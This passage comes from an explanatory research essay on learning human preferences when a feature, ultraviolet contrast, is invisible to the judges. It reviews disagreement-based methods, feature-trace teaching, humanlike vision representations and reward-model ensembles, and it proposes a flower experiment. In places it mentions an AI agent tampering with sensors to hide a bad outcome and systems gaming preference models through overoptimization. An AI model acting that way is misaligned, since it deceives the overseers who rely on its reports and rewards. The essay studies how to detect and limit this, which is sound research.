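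These methods also require a rough estimate of how often the rival rules disagree. If two heads each answer yes half the time and their answers are independent, they will disagree on about half the pictures, so DivDis works best when the real features conflict that often. D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models to disagree as much as possible, which suits features that always conflict in the new pictures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirmed that both methods are sensitive to the mixture of unlabelled data.

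*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that lets engineers set a minimum share of pictures on which the heads should disagree. ACE finds the pictures where the heads already differ most and trains the heads to differ more confidently on those pictures only. On the original bird dataset, which includes a few mismatched backgrounds in training, two heads trained with a minimum of 50% correctly classified 92.8% of birds and 90.7% of backgrounds, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis. With a minimum of 10%, ACE's accuracy fell to 88.9% and 74.0%.

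Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can satisfy the training procedure by disagreeing about something irrelevant. Adding heads may not help, since *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that producing more rules did not solve the problems it found. It also reports that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

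Another test of ACE used sensors that an AI agent can tamper with to hide a bad outcome. ACE had to learn from trustworthy cases and then distinguish real successes from faked ones. On a task about a diamond in a vault, it came within one percentage point of the best method, which, unlike ACE, uses information from several separate sensors. This test comes closest to involving a hidden feature, but the tampering hides a fact, whether the diamond is there, and people already know that they want it to be.

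People could perceive the birds, backgrounds, smiles, words and coins in the other tests. If ultraviolet contrast had matched warmth in every room the lighting judges saw, DivDis might well find a rule for each when given unlabelled rooms where the two differ. It would then ask a judge to compare a warm room with a cool one with high ultraviolet contrast, and the judge would pick the warm one. DivDis would keep the warmth rule and give ultraviolet contrast no weight, just as it would have if the lamps had varied the two independently.

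The CoinRun question would fail in the same way if the coin were visible only in ultraviolet light. One picture would show the character at the end of the level and the other would show it at an unremarkable spot, so a person might reasonably choose the first. Finding the two rules would still be useful, because engineers would learn before the system began designing rooms that the training data had not separated them.

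### Teaching the missing feature

Sometimes a person perceives a feature that the machine lacks. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot represents only the cup's angle and its height above the table, it may learn the wrong thing from the push.

The robot first estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, it prompts the person for *feature traces*. To give one, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. The method treats the feature as decreasing along the path, so every pair of positions on it provides a comparison. A path of 39 positions, the average in the main experiments, gives 741 comparisons.

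A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the feature's strength in place of an option's score. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

With ten traces from an expert, the robot learned most of the six test features well, including distance from a laptop and keeping away from a person. It also estimated the true reward more accurately than a standard method that learned from full demonstrations of the task, even though the demonstrations contained more positions. But the network had trouble when it received both the positions and the rotation of the arm, because the two were correlated in the traces, so Bobu and colleagues gave it only one or the other.

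Twelve people then taught three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. Their features did not differ significantly in accuracy from those experts taught (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on their features were more accurate than those the standard method learned from expert demonstrations, although experts supplied the corrections that set the features' weights. All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach.

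A follow-up by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, had people teach a robot every feature from scratch. This approach usually outperformed the standard method, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features.

The teacher could see all of these features, and the method could hardly work otherwise. A person has to notice that something is wrong before pushing the arm, and has to know which way the feature decreases. The lighting judges would never object to an ultraviolet pattern, because they could not see it. A meter would let them arrange rooms from most to least ultraviolet contrast, but the system can already do that. It lacks the weight to give that contrast, which this method learns from the push.

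The more recent *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions* also deal only with features that people can perceive once the robot points them out.

### Making a model's categories more human

A model might extend preferences better if it grouped things as people do. Google DeepMind researchers tested part of this idea by asking people and vision models to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background and texture.

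*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) describes a method for extending human similarity judgments to new pictures. A vision model represents each picture as a point in a many-dimensional space, with similar pictures close together. The researchers had a large set of human odd-one-out choices, but it covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a big model directly. They instead adjusted one model's space to match the human choices, used this "teacher" to produce millions of choices about other pictures, and trained other models on those choices.

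The test compared the models' choices with new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models matched the most common human choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained models matched it 66% to 69% of the time. An individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the retrained models predicted the most common answer better than a typical person did.

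The retrained models were also more uncertain about choices that took people longer. In tests where a model had to learn each category from a single example, retraining improved 32 of 40 results. The human groupings therefore contain information useful for more than imitating people.

But retraining also weakens distinctions and resemblances that people don't use. One model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar colour, texture or background, and retraining moved the lizards towards other animals. That helps with recognising animals, but the old arrangement might be better for judging how well lizards are camouflaged. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, because human judgement contains flaws and contradictions.

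The pictures were ordinary photographs, so nobody tested the method on a feature humans cannot perceive. If engineers used it on rooms, people would judge two rooms that differed only in ultraviolet contrast to be the same. Training could then give both rooms the same representation, and any part of the system that relied on that representation could not tell them apart. It could not protect the curtains or warn anyone that the value of the pattern was unsettled. Similar training on retinal photographs might remove the signs, invisible to eye doctors, that allowed a model to tell men's eyes from women's.

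Muttenthaler and colleagues limit such losses by penalizing large changes to a model's internal settings. Engineers could also keep the original measurements for predicting effects and use the more humanlike representation only to judge how a room looks. That would be sensible, but it would amount to ignoring the ultraviolet pattern's appearance.

### Being careful where models disagree

Engineers often train several preference models, called an *ensemble*, on the same choices and combine their scores. A cautious system might use the lowest score from any member, or subtract points when the members disagree. This resembles the worst-case rule, except that training determines the range of weights.

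*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this on text, using a large preference model in place of people, as Gao's team had. When a system generated many answers and picked the one with the best combined score, combining the scores cautiously kept the true score from falling as the search continued, and in some cases improved the result by up to 70%. When the system was instead trained to raise its scores, the ensemble prevented this decline only when combined with a suitable penalty for moving too far from the original system.

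Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that preference models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once a system was trained to score well on them. Combining the models into an ensemble helped, and it helped more when their general training on text differed than when only their later training on preferences did. But even the more varied ensembles sometimes rewarded bad answers because every member had a similar flaw.

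In the lighting system, such agreement could be almost complete. If ultraviolet contrast varied independently in the training rooms, ten preference models would all give it a weight near zero. They would all score plan C, the room flooded with ultraviolet light, at about 8.2 and plan A at about 8, so plan C would win even if each plan were judged by its lowest score. If ultraviolet contrast instead equalled warmth in every training room, the usual penalty on large weights would push all ten linear models towards the same wrong weights.

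Sharing most of a network among ensemble members saves a great deal of computing, but it might make this worse. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the members differ only in their final layer, so if the shared layers discard a feature, no member can use it.

Engineers can also search for models that disagree. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a finished model and searches for settings that keep its accuracy but change its individual predictions. Because this requires no retraining, engineers could generate many variants of a preference model and check whether any depend on ultraviolet contrast. Eerlings and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs of objects and animals. Chest X-rays can contain information that radiologists miss, but the test measured only how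 much the models' predictions differed, not whether such information caused the differences. The ensemble studies used text that people could read.

### An experiment with a feature that judges cannot see

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these tests deliberately included a feature people could not perceive and then measured what people thought of it. The experimenters could grade most of the methods because they knew the intended answer, such as the bird or the coin. With a hidden feature, they would have to collect people's judgements and record each method's predictions before revealing the feature.

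Flowers would be a convenient subject, since many have ultraviolet markings that people can't see. Researchers could photograph several thousand arrangements with a camera that records ultraviolet and near-infrared light as well as red, green and blue. Judges would compare ordinary colour photographs, while the preference models would receive all five bands. Arrangements with warmer colours would also have stronger ultraviolet markings in one version of the training set, while the two would vary independently in another.

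The researchers would first have to check that the hidden bands did not affect the judges. They could show the judges pairs of photographs that were identical in visible light but came from recordings with different hidden bands. The judges' choices should split evenly, and about 2,400 independent comparisons would measure the split to within 2 percentage points. The screen would emit no ultraviolet light, so a clear departure from an even split would point to a flaw in the procedure.

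Each method would then predict which member of a new pair people would prefer once they could see the hidden bands, or report that the choices so far were not enough to determine this. Researchers could also check whether DivDis or ACE had found a rule that used ultraviolet light, whether the ensemble members disagreed about it, and whether a model with more human categories could still distinguish the pairs. Feature Expansive Reward Learning could be used only once the judges could see the markings and teach them.

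The researchers would randomly assign judges to different displays that reveal the markings, such as a violet glow, grey speckle or a change in brightness. Some judges should see markings taken from a different arrangement, to check whether people simply like added detail. The judges would compare the pairs on the first day and again a month later. The researchers could grade the predictions against any preference that held under nearly all the displays. For the other pairs, the best answer would be that the preference is unsettled.

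The most interesting outcome would be a method that predicted these preferences better than chance. For example, people who like symmetrical patterns in visible light might also like symmetrical ultraviolet markings, in which case a model could predict their choices by treating ultraviolet as if it were visible. If the model were right 56% of the time, researchers would need about 540 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that it did better than chance.

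In a simpler version, judges would compare abstract patterns in shades of grey while the models received them in full colour, and the judges would later see the colours too. Most people can see colour, so the researchers would not have to choose a way of translating it. The drawback is that people already have tastes in colour, whereas few have any in ultraviolet markings. But the colour version would cost little to run, and if a method treated choices between grey patterns as settling the value of colour, engineers would have little reason to rely on it for ultraviolet light.
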